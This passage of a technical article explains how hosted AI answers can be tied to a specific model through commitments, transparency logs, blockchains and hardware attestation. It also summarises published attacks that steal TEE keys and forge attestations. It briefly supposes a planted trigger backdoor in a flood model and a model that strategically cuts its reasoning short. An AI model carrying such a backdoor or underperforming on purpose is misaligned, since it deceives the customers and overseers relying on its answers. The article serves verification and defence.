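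Commitments also let an evaluator connect a test report to the model in use. The evaluator runs the tests and obtains evidence that the answers came from a model with a particular commitment. It then signs a report containing that commitment, the date and the test settings. If the evidence attached to a later forecast contains the same commitment, the warehouse owner knows that the report is about the model that made the forecast. Neither the evaluator nor the owner needs to see the weights.

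It is hard to decide how much the commitment should cover. If it covers only the weights, a report on Mythos appears to apply to Fable, even though the classifiers change what users get. If it covers everything, correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt invalidates the report. Separate commitments to the weights and to the rest of the service would help, as long as the developer lets outsiders see which one has changed. An evaluator could then keep its findings about the weights' capabilities and repeat only the tests that depend on the safeguards. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction in words by naming the configuration tested in each section of the Fable 5.1 card.

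### A faithful copy of a bad model

Suppose an employee of the research firm trained the flood model to stay below 0.8 whenever gauge 2's reading ends in a 7. The firm, unaware of the backdoor, signs the model and publishes its commitment. Every later check succeeds, because the backdoor was in the weights before anyone hashed them. The checks also succeed for a model that underestimates floods in the warehouse's district because the firm trained it mainly on records from the richer city upstream.

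A fixed configuration also does not guarantee that a model will reason equally thoroughly each time. Song excludes the case where a model strategically shortens its reasoning under the committed prompt. The weights, prompt and settings are then exactly as promised, but the answer is worse than the customer had reason to expect.

The commitment does make the damage from a hidden fault easier to trace. If an evaluator discovers the trick with gauge 2 in May, the insurer and the owner can identify every forecast that the faulty version made and work out which payments it prevented.

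## What does a public ledger add?

Tracing those forecasts in May requires unaltered records from the winter. If the host has the only copy, it can delete an awkward forecast or add one with a false date. A public ledger prevents this by giving copies to people the host doesn't control. Transparency logs and blockchains do this in different ways.

### One operator, many checkers

The best-known transparency logs list website certificates. A browser accepts that it has reached a bank's real site because a certification authority has signed a certificate for the bank's domain. If a thief tricks an authority into signing another certificate for that domain, a fake site looks genuine. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs in which the bank can notice a certificate it never asked for.

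The mechanism works for any kind of record. Suppose the host submits each morning's flood forecast to such a log. The operator adds the forecast to the end of the list and returns a signed timestamp, which amounts to a promise to include it in the log. At regular intervals, the operator also builds a Merkle tree over the whole list and signs the root, the number of entries and the time. This signed statement is called a *tree head*.

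The owner can then ask for an *inclusion proof*, which shows that a forecast is in the list behind a given tree head. The proof consists of the neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root, like the two that confirmed gauge 3. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) has 20 levels, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. If the operator signed a timestamp for the forecast but can't produce this proof later, the owner has evidence of misconduct.

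A *consistency proof* shows that today's list is yesterday's list with something added at the end. Suppose the log held six forecasts yesterday and holds seven today:

```
   yesterday's root               today's root
      /        \                   /        \
     P          Q                 P        H(Q, R)
 (1 to 4)   (5 and 6)         (1 to 4)     /     \

Q       R
                                     (5 and 6)   (7)
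```

The owner has kept yesterday's root, and the operator sends P, Q and R. The owner hashes P with Q, which should give yesterday's root. The owner then hashes Q with R, and P with the result, which should give today's root. If both match, the same P and Q went into both roots, so the first six forecasts have not changed. If the operator had altered forecast 3, no single value of P would fit both roots. In a log of about a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

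### Two histories, each of them consistent

A dishonest operator can pass all these checks by keeping two logs, a trick known as a *split view*. On 14 March it could show the insurer a log containing 0.79 and the owner a log containing 0.83, then extend each one properly. Laurie and colleagues admit that an operator can evade their auditing in this way, and they conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Apple forbids the certificate logs it accepts from showing conflicting trees to different people, but the rule alone does not reveal when an operator breaks it.

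The usual remedy is to appoint witnesses, independent organisations that each remember the last tree head they signed. Before signing a new tree head, a witness requires a proof that it is consistent with the last one. Users accept only tree heads that enough witnesses have signed. Suppose there are five witnesses and users require three signatures. Any two groups of three out of five share a member, so an operator with two histories needs at least one witness to sign both, and an honest witness will refuse. If users required only two signatures, the operator could get one history signed by two witnesses and the other by a different two.

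Sigstore has been slow to add witnessing to Rekor, its log of signatures on models and other software. When it announced a redesigned version in *Rekor v2 GA*, it promised built-in witnessing "soon". It has since decided to keep the first version as its public default for the foreseeable future, though developers can opt in to the second.

Witnesses check only that entries are added to the log and never changed or removed, so signers still have to watch it for models logged under their name that they never signed. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a free program that lets anyone with a GitHub repository monitor Rekor this way. Trail of Bits suggests a hosted alert service as the next step, since few people will run a monitor themselves.

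Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that run the larger models behind the company's AI features. Apple records the measurement of every software release, a hash of the loaded code, in its own public log. A user's phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurement matches an entry, so a server running unlisted software can't read it. Apple also publishes the software for inspection within 90 days of the log entry. Until then, a phone may send requests to servers running a release that no outsider has examined, but Apple can't later remove the entry without detection.

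### Many computers and a program that pays

To post a forecast on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains with smart contracts, the host signs a message called a transaction and sends it to the network. About every twelve seconds, one computer proposes a block, which is an ordered batch of transactions. The other computers run the same transactions and vote for the block only if they get the same result. After about 15 minutes, the block normally has enough votes that anyone who reversed it would forfeit very large deposits. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old forecast would change every later block.

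The flood contract runs as part of this process, so it can check the evidence and pay the owner in one step. A participant in the forum thread *ERC-8004*, about a draft standard for AI agents, gave a similar example. Alice wants to pay Bob to run a job, and neither trusts the other. Alice deposits the price in a contract, which pays Bob if an agreed third party re-runs the job and confirms the result, or if Bob proves that he ran it in a trusted execution environment. The contract could also pay Bob unless Alice objects in time.

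A blockchain is also hard to switch off. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though some other chains have had several. Apple's rules for certificate logs require 99% uptime, which allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year. If such a log were down on the wet morning, the flood contract would have no record to act on.

### Posting an 18.78 MB proof

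Suppose the host wants to post a complete proof of inference, and the file is 18.78 MB, a size that one current system produces. Ethereum charges for data and computation in units called gas. Under a rule introduced in May 2025, a transaction consisting mostly of data costs 40 gas for each non-zero byte. Nearly all the bytes of a proof are non-zero, so:

18,780,000 bytes × 40 gas ≈ 750 million gas

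At the end of 2025, a block could hold 60 million gas, so the proof would fill twelve and a half blocks. No single transaction could use more than about 16.8 million gas, so the host would have to split the file into 45 pieces. The fee depends on the market. At a billionth of an ether per unit of gas and 2,000 dollars per ether, it would be 1,500 dollars. Ethereum's developers raise the block limit from time to time, but even at 200 million gas the proof would fill nearly four blocks.

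Ethereum also sells temporary space in "blobs" of about 128 kilobytes. *AZR* (Virani, 2026) puts their price at roughly a tenth of the ordinary price. The proof would need about 150 blobs. But contracts can't read a blob's contents, and the network discards them after about 18 days, so blobs are useful only if somebody checks the proof elsewhere before then.

Posting and storing a 32-byte hash takes less than 50,000 gas, or about ten cents at the same prices. The hash stops the host from replacing the proof later. It does not preserve the proof, so somebody still has to keep the file and provide it when asked.

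A host with many customers can save more gas by putting many answers in one Merkle tree and posting only its root. With 1,024 answers in the tree, the host gives each customer an inclusion proof of ten hashes, or 320 bytes, and posting the root takes less than 50 gas per answer.

The flood contract has to check the proof before paying, so it needs more than a hash or a root. The host can produce a second, much shorter proof that the first proof passes its check. For high-risk requests, Virani proposes Groth16, a proof system whose proofs stay the same size however long the computation was. But each new program needs its own trusted setup, a preparatory step that creates secrets, and anyone who kept those secrets could forge proofs.

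### The flood contract's record

Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, outline a record for AI answers on a blockchain. The hardware signs a hash of the question, a hash of the answer and a nonce. A contract then looks up the program's measurement in a registry of approved models. The flood contract needs more fields, because the payout also depends on where the readings came from and how old they are:

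| Field | Bytes | Content on 14 March |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 8 | The number of the owner's policy |
| Nonce | 32 | The contract's random number for that morning, issued at 06:05, which the model also uses as its random seed |
| Model | 32 | The commitment to the version in force |
| Readings | 32 | The Merkle root of the four gauge readings |
| Reading time | 8 | 06:00 |
| Agency's signature | 64 | Covers the root and the reading time |
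| Forecast | 8 | 0.83 |
| Evidence | 32 | The hash of the attestation or proof of inference |
| Host's signature | 64 | Covers all the other fields |

This comes to 280 bytes, which the host sends with the evidence. The contract compares the nonce and the model with the expected values, checks both signatures and rejects readings more than, say, three hours old. It also checks that the evidence covers this nonce, this model, these readings and this forecast, because the host could otherwise attach a valid proof of some other run. If everything passes and the forecast is above 0.8, the contract pays.

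The record has no field for the time of posting, because the blockchain supplies it. If the record enters a block at 06:40, the host must have finished it by then. The host can't have begun it before 06:05, because the nonce didn't exist until then. Without the nonce, there would be no limit on how early the host could have begun, since people can post old data at any time.

### Registries for AI agents

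Some projects aim to create a public directory of AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions for its user. The most prominent is ERC-8004, the draft standard from the forum thread. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file with the agent's name, description and internet addresses. The Reputation Registry stores ratings from clients. The Validation Registry is meant for checks on particular pieces of work. To request a check, an agent's owner names a validator and posts a hash of the inputs and outputs. The validator, who might re-run the work or verify a proof, replies with a score from 0 to 100 and can add a hash of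 the evidence.

Only the Validation Registry would help show which model had run, and it is not in regular use. QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it in April as running only on test networks. In September, Singh reported that the developers had withdrawn it for rework and that it was not part of the official deployment. The standard fields of an agent's registration file include no commitment to a model, so an operator can replace the model and keep the old ratings. The owner can also sell the agent's identity along with its ratings.

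The other two registries have grown quickly, but much of what they contain is worthless. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 in total. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. The study also flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as apparently acting together under many names. Without their reviews, more than three quarters of the rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base would have had no valid ratings left. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

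*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains up to 3 August. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but 2% of the ratings, while Base had 79% of the ratings. A little-known tracking service put the number of registrations at 941,317 in October. According to ASPERN's *Independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*, 22% of the registrations had a readable file, and 683 of the 2,579 hosts ASPERN contacted answered.

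Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents a rival design that doesn't use a blockchain. Its draft specifications tie each agent to an internet domain, a certificate and an entry in a transparency log. This identifies the organisation behind an agent more clearly than a numbered token does, but neither method establishes which weights the organisation is running.

### False, missing and exposed entries

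Nobody can quietly delete the fake ratings from a permanent record, and everyone sees the same ones, but they are still fake. If the flood contract accepted forecasts without evidence, the blockchain would preserve a false 0.79 as reliably as a true 0.83. Similarly, according to Ethereum's specification, the chain can establish that a registration file belongs to an agent, but not that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

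A ledger also can't show what the host never posted. With the flood contract, a missing record is noticeable because one is due every morning. If none has arrived by noon, the owner can call the contract, which takes the host's deposit and refers the claim to an adjuster. Rerunning the model won't get the host a lower forecast either, because the nonce fixes the random seed. A chatbot company's records follow no such timetable, so if it logs only 900,000 conversations out of a million, outsiders can't tell that any are missing. A customer with a signed receipt for one conversation can demand an inclusion proof for it, but that proof doesn't show whether the others were logged.

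Apple handles omission by having the user's phone reject servers whose software is not in the log. Browsers can likewise reject certificates that are not logged. This works well for things people need before they start, such as a software release or a model commitment, but it does not help with an answer that the host computed and then threw away.

A public ledger can also reveal too much. Blockchains do not keep data confidential by default, as Allen and colleagues point out. Competitors could see from the flood record when the warehouse received 50,000 euros. Frequent postings would show how much business the host does, and a new model commitment would reveal that the research firm had changed its model. A hash that nobody can delete is a serious problem if it is of a patient's question to a medical chatbot and somebody can guess the wording, although Ethereum counts this permanence as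 a strength of ERC-8004.

It is sensible to keep personal data off the ledger and post only commitments mixed with secret random numbers. If the company later erases the question and its random number, the value left on the ledger won't help anyone guess the question, though the posting time will still be visible.

### Is a transparency log enough?

Both designs fix the latest time at which a record can have been made and make it hard to rewrite. They differ in who controls the list and what happens after someone posts to it:

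| | Transparency log with witnesses | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the entries | One operator | Many computers under common rules |
| Rewriting or split views | Witnesses and users can detect them | A large share of the network would have to collude |
| Refusing an entry | The operator can do it | Other computers can include what one leaves out |
| Waiting time | A few seconds in Rekor v2 | About a quarter of an hour on Ethereum |
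| Who pays | Usually the operator | The sender, for every posting |
| Consequences | People or their software have to act | A contract can move money |

The argument for a log is that most users of hosted models need to know that the company has shown everyone the same model commitment and hasn't changed it secretly, and they don't need a contract to move money. A log with witnesses provides this assurance cheaply, and its cost doesn't depend on the price of a cryptocurrency. An operator who signs two incompatible tree heads also creates evidence that anyone can check and that a court or regulator can act on. Apple's system doesn't need a blockchain because the phone itself enforces the rule.

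A blockchain is worth using when the parties want payment to happen without going to court and can't agree on who should run the log. A log operator bribed by the insurer could refuse the host's record on the morning it was needed. The witnesses would not notice, because they check only the list that the operator gives them. Even if the owner later proved misconduct, that alone wouldn't get the owner paid for the flooded stock. On a blockchain, the insurer would have to keep the record out of block after block, each proposed by a different computer.

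A witnessed log therefore looks sufficient for publishing model commitments, software releases and test reports. A blockchain is easier to justify for the flood contract, but the research firm could still list its approved versions in a log. The host could then send the contract a witnessed tree head and a 640-byte inclusion proof with each forecast. Revocations would have to go directly to the contract, because an inclusion proof doesn't show whether the firm has since withdrawn its approval.

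## How does hardware attestation show which model is running?

A trusted execution environment for a hosted model is usually a *confidential virtual machine*. An ordinary virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. A cloud company runs many on one server, and the program that manages them, the hypervisor, can read and change everything in their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key the hypervisor never receives and detects changes made from outside the machine. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

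A remote user cannot tell a confidential machine from an ordinary one. Attestation gives the user evidence that the protection is on and that the right software is running behind it.

### One request on 14 March

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the attestation procedure for AMD's chips. Suppose the flood model runs on one of them, and the warehouse owner's computer checks the machine before sending it the morning's readings.

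The host starts the machine by loading its first software into memory, one small page at a time. For each page, a security processor on the AMD chip updates a running hash:

new hash = SHA-384(old hash, hash of the page's contents, its address, its type, its permissions)

Each value depends on the one before, so changing a byte, moving a page or loading two pages in the opposite order gives a different result. The final value, called the launch measurement, typically covers the firmware, the Linux kernel and its start-up settings, a small initial file system and the processor's starting state.

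Once the machine is running, its software generates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key in protected memory. The owner's computer sends a nonce. The software then asks the security processor for a report and supplies 64 bytes for the report's REPORT_DATA field. Here, those bytes would be a hash of the nonce and the public key.

The nonce rules out an old report, but the host could still forward the nonce to an honest machine, pass on that machine's report, and handle the owner's readings somewhere else. To prevent this, the owner can encrypt the readings with the key covered by the report, so that only the machine that produced the report can read them.

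The security processor signs the report, which is about a kilobyte long. The signing key depends on secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacturing and on the version of the chip's firmware. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each family of processors, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual chip. The owner's computer checks this chain of signatures back to the root key. It should already have a copy of the root key, because someone who controls the network could send it a false one. It should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates.

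A valid signature shows only that a genuine AMD chip made the report. The computer must also check that REPORT_DATA matches its nonce and the key it received, that the firmware is recent enough, and that debugging, which would let the host read the virtual machine's memory, is off. Finally, it compares the launch measurement with the expected value.

The software's publisher provides the expected measurement. A researcher can check it independently by compiling the published source code, but only if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that compiling the code produces exactly the same bytes every time. Even a different timestamp in the compiled program would change the measurement. Someone must also read the source to check for backdoors, because a program that contains one can still match its expected measurement.

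If everything matches, the owner's computer encrypts the four readings and sends them.

### Adding Intel and the GPU

Intel's TDX works in much the same way, with an extra step. The processor first makes a report that only the same processor can verify. A separate protected program on the server, the quoting enclave, then checks this report and signs a version, called a *quote*, that outsiders can verify through Intel's certificates. TDX also has run-time measurement registers, to which software can add hashes after launch.

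Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, which need their own protection. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the GPU encrypts its traffic with the processor and with other GPUs, and it signs a report on its firmware and settings. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a checker that verifies this report together with the TDX quote. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the certificate chain passes verification.

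The checker must also know that the two reports belong together, because the host could otherwise show a good GPU's report while attaching an unprotected GPU. The software in the virtual machine can prevent this by checking the attached GPU before relying on it, as *PAL*M* (2026) requires. If the launch measurement covers the software that makes this check, an owner who accepts the processor's report can rely on the GPU check too. The software can also put a hash of the GPU's report in REPORT_DATA, so the owner can verify both reports.

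### Approved software with the wrong weights

These measurements may not cover the model. The GPU reports its firmware and settings, and the launch measurement leaves out anything the software loads after boot, from a disk or over the network. Operators usually load weights this way because weights are large and operators want to change models without rebuilding the machine. A bribed host could start the approved software, obtain a valid report, and then attach a disk containing a retrained flood model.

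One remedy is for the approved software to hash the weights as it loads them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes this for an open-source server running a model whose weights stay secret. The server adds the hash to the signed evidence, for example in REPORT_DATA or a run-time register. The owner can trust the hash because the launch measurement identifies the server code that calculated it, and anyone can read that code.

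Software can't set a run-time register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

new register = H(old register, hash of the weights)

If the server later loads a second model and records it in the same way, the register changes again, and nobody can feasibly find an entry that would restore the old value. This works only if the server records every load. If its code can swap the weights without recording the change, the register stays the same, and outsiders can discover the flaw only by reading the source code.

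Because hashing a large model for every question would take too long, the system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result. For each answer, it signs a statement that covers the model's hash, the inputs, the system prompt, the output and the checker's nonce. This is close to what the flood contract needs, because it links the output of 0.83 to particular weights and readings.

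The same method can link an answer to the safety test results of the model that produced it. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a trusted execution environment runs the test and publishes an attestation that binds the result to the model's hash. A user can later receive evidence linking their prompt and the response to the model and its test result.

Another remedy is an integrity-checked disk. The operator puts the weights on a read-only disk, builds a Merkle tree over its blocks, and puts the root in the kernel's start-up settings, which the launch measurement covers. Whenever the software reads a block, the kernel checks it against the root. Linux does this with dm-verity, which Asad and colleagues mention as a way to extend trust beyond launch.

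A 4,096-byte block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes each, so the hash tree for a 100-gigabyte disk, which has about 24 million blocks, needs four levels and takes up less than 1% extra space. If the host alters a single weight, the kernel refuses to read the block that contains it. The launch measurement identifies the model because a new model needs a new root and therefore a new measurement, though operators may find this inconvenient.

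### Releasing the decryption key

A developer with secret weights also worries that the host will copy them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the usual safeguard, decrypting the weights only inside the protected environment and only after attestation succeeds.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a proposed open format called the Weight Custody Manifest. Each manifest identifies a model's weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present. The model's developer and the custodian of the decryption key both sign it.

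When a machine requests the key to the model's weights, the custodian's service sends it a single-use challenge. The machine replies with an attestation that covers the challenge and a temporary public key. If the attestation satisfies the manifest, the service encrypts the weights' key with that public key. A host that relays another machine's attestation gets only an encrypted key that it can't decrypt.

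The machine must renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the machine must stop serving and erase the key. The research firm could use this as a practical way to withdraw the version that misreads gauge 2, as long as the machine has a clock that the host can't turn back.

Key release protects the firm more directly than it protects the owner. If an approved server can also load other, unencrypted weights, the host could still substitute a model. The owner can rule this out only if the server's code refuses any weights that the manifest doesn't name.

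The format has not reached version 1.0. In a public example, the service released a key to the approved software and withheld it from a modified version, but the attestations were synthetic and the key was a placeholder. The project's own 91 test cases all passed, but they do not include cryptographic checks of GPU evidence.

### Which computation wrote the answer?

Suppose the machine holds two approved flood models, a large one that gives 0.83 and a small one that gives 0.79. The measurements list both models, and they stay the same if an attacker exploits a bug in the server to send the request to the small model or overwrite the large model's answer.

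*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called EVOLVE. It keeps each model's code in its own region of memory, with separate regions for the input and the output. Before deployment, a modified compiler changes the program so that nearly all its memory writes go through a monitor, as do calls whose destination the program works out as it runs. The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware, so the launch measurement covers it.

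When the owner requests the large model, the monitor allows only that model's code, and any shared code it uses, to write to the output region. If the small model's code tries to write 0.79 there, the monitor blocks the write and records a violation. It keeps four flags:

| Flag | Set to 1 if |
|---|---|
| Begin | The requested model started |
| Finish | It returned |
| Memory writes | The monitor detected no forbidden write |
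| Indirect calls | The monitor detected no forbidden call |

At the end, the monitor puts the input, the output and the flags into the REPORT_DATA field of a TDX report. The owner accepts the answer only if all four flags are 1. Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified the functions that perform the monitor's security checks, though not the monitor as a whole.

The tests of EVOLVE used decision trees and small neural networks, the largest of which took up 29 megabytes. With EVOLVE running, requests took 1.07 times as long on average for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the networks. The slowdown varied widely because each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, however much arithmetic the program does between writes. In the worst case, a request took 3.73 times as long, but EVOLVE never added more than two milliseconds to a request.

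EVOLVE could suit a small flood-forecasting model that runs entirely on the processor, since a two-millisecond delay would make no difference to the forecast. It can't yet cover a large language model on a GPU, because the monitor doesn't detect what the GPU writes to its own memory, and NVIDIA's drivers need a full operating system kernel, which the present design doesn't support.

### Who offers attested inference?

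In the best-known example, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the phone rejects servers running unlisted software. Google and Meta also run private AI clouds, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for such services, argues that outsiders can hardly verify Google's system because Google has released neither its source code nor a compiled program to inspect.

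*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. The service processes prompts and answers in attested hardware that is meant to keep OpenAI from reading them. This makes it harder to watch for misuse, a problem OpenAI has been working on separately. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's requests and tell OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of a problem.

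Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have published a design meant to protect both the customer's data and the model's weights. It covers two options: AI chips with built-in protection, and a protected environment on the processor that serves as a bridge to the AI chip. *OpenPcc* points out that the paper gives only a high-level overview and no deployable software.

Several smaller companies already sell attested inference to the public, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). Tinfoil runs each model on its own confidential GPU. With Phala's *Private Inference*, the customer's software requests a TDX quote with a fresh nonce and checks it on the customer's own computer before sending a prompt. The market is still small. Phala handled 40 to 75 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, or at most 0.3%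 of the marketplace's traffic, until OpenRouter disconnected it during the security incidents of November 2026.

These services mainly sell privacy, which doesn't require them to identify the weights, because software that keeps prompts secret does so regardless of which model is running. A customer who wants to detect model substitution should therefore check whether the evidence includes a hash of the weights, since a "verified" label may not cover them.

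### The loss of speed

Measured slowdowns on current GPUs range from almost none to about 40%. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a single H100 on Google's cloud. With protection on, Mistral-7B's output fell from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239, or 15%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell from 994 to 820, or 17%. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the loss by the slower speed. The average wait for the first token rose by 22% and 28%, respectively.

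Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, found much smaller losses on NVIDIA's newer B200. They ran each test on the same server with protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Standard software not adjusted for confidential computing lost 30 to 40% in some tests.

The arithmetic runs at almost full speed, and the delay comes mainly from encrypted communication. Sending one instruction from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. In a test program that sent 181 instructions for each step of text generation, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded the instructions in advance and sent them as one package, a step took only 1.04 times as long. Training on eight GPUs still lost 10 to 13% of its speed, because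 the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

Tests on another recent GPU, the H200, fit this explanation. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a large penalty for short inputs and small batches of requests, which shrinks as the GPU does more arithmetic. Attestation added no measurable delay to inference in those tests. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) likewise reports negligible extra delay with a model of about 32 billion parameters. An operator who configures the software well can probably offer attested inference at close to the ordinary price.

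### Checking a report on a blockchain

The simplest way to use a public ledger is to log the reports. Miller describes public logs that record attestations and code changes, so an auditor can find out months later what was running on a particular day.

The flood contract itself has to verify the report. Automata provides smart contracts that check Intel quotes, either by running the whole verification on the blockchain or by checking a short zero-knowledge proof that someone else ran it. These contracts also need current copies of Intel's certificates and revocation lists, which Automata keeps on the blockchain.

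Full verification takes about 4 to 5 million gas, according to Automata, or 8 to 10 dollars at the prices used earlier. The version with a proof uses about 300,000 gas, or 60 cents, but Automata says generating the proof takes two to five minutes with one of the available systems. That delay is acceptable for a two-day flood forecast. With daily checks, the proofs would reduce annual blockchain fees from around 3,000 dollars to 220, before the cost of generating them.

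A quote can pass this check even if the wrong model ran. Automata's contract returns the contents of the quote, the status of the chip's firmware and a list of relevant security advisories. The flood contract must still compare the software's measurement and the weights' hash with the approved values, and check that REPORT_DATA matches that morning's record.

Verifying a quote only occasionally can save more money. OpenGradient, another provider, uses a registry of attested machines on a blockchain. In the flood case, the machine would generate a signing key and include it in its quote. The contract would verify the quote once and register the key. Each morning, the machine would sign the forecast together with the nonce, the readings and the hash of the weights. The contract would then check only this signature, which costs a few thousand gas.

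Once a key is registered, the contract keeps accepting it even after someone discovers a flaw in the chip or the software. Requiring a new quote every week would limit how long this lasts, at about 60 cents per quote. But a new quote doesn't help if an attacker can forge one, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that a forged TDX quote passed Automata's check on a test network.

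## Can whoever controls the machine forge an attestation?

A host that copies the signing key out of one genuine chip can forge attestations for any software on any computer, because a checker can't tell signatures made with the stolen key from the chip's own. Several research teams have extracted such keys, some with cheap equipment and one with software alone.

On 14 March, a bribed host with a stolen key could run the flood model on an ordinary server and change the result. The host could then use the key to sign a report containing the approved software's launch measurement, which is public, the hash of the agreed weights, that morning's nonce and a forecast of 0.79. The measurement is evidence only because a genuine chip signs only the measurement it has calculated itself.

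On Intel servers, the critical key belongs to a small Intel program called the provisioning certification enclave. Intel certifies this key, and the program uses it to certify the keys that sign quotes. An attacker who steals it can forge quotes for both TDX and SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. AMD's signing key is harder to reach because it stays inside the security processor, away from main memory.

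### What a device on the memory wires can learn

The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to the memory chips. On current servers this encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (the encrypted form) until the encryption key changes. Suppose a program stores "yes" or "no" at one address every morning. A device on the wires between the processor and the memory might see this:

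| Morning | Value stored | Ciphertext on the wires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | no | 8f3a |
| Tuesday | yes | c471 |
| Wednesday | no | 8f3a |

The device can't decrypt 8f3a, but it reveals that Monday's and Wednesday's values were the same, so anyone who learns one some other way also knows the other. A signing key is much longer than a yes or no, but signing software typically uses it a few bits at a time, looking up each piece in a small table. Someone who can recognise the table entries can work out the key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key by watching a single signing operation.

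The encryption also lacks a cryptographic check that the memory has returned the latest data from the right address. A device that redirects requests can therefore make the processor accept old or misplaced ciphertext.

Chip makers accepted these weaknesses for the sake of speed. Keysight (2025) explains that server encryption must keep up with hundreds of gigabytes of traffic a second, which leaves little room for fresh random numbers or integrity checks. The earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

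### Three attacks with a small circuit board

In September and October 2025, researchers announced three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the computer.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
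| Cost of equipment | Under 50 euros | Under 1,000 dollars | Under 1,000 dollars |
| Access needed | The motherboard and privileged software | The memory and the operating system | The memory and the operating system |
| Method | Redirects memory requests | Watches traffic | Watches traffic |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM device. The same group had tricked processors in 2024 by making two memory addresses lead to the same place, and Intel and AMD responded by adding checks when a server starts. According to The Hacker News (2025), the new device behaves normally during those checks and starts redirecting memory requests later. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Intel (2025) accepts that the method can expose SGX attestation keys. The team also bypassed attestation on AMD servers with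 up-to-date firmware.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes with an attack called WireTap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that quotes forged with the key passed Intel's own verification software. The researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks, including Secret Network, which runs smart contracts on encrypted data. They joined its test network with a forged attestation, and the network sent their machine the secret seed that its members share.

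Chuang and colleagues, from the same universities, extended the method to DDR5 memory and TDX with TEE.fail. They used second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of watching a server's memory at about 170,000 dollars. *Physical integrity* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute attack. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, which a host already has.

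The Intel machines were fully updated, and Intel's checks gave them the highest rating, so a rule that accepts only current firmware would not have helped. The researchers put nonsense in the measurement fields of one forged TDX quote, and it still passed verification with that rating. A careful checker would reject those values, but an attacker can just as easily copy the approved ones.

TEE.fail also affects attestation for large models on GPUs. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, without any hardware protection. They did not need to steal NVIDIA's key, because an attacker who can forge a TDX quote can falsely claim to have run the software that checks the attached GPU.

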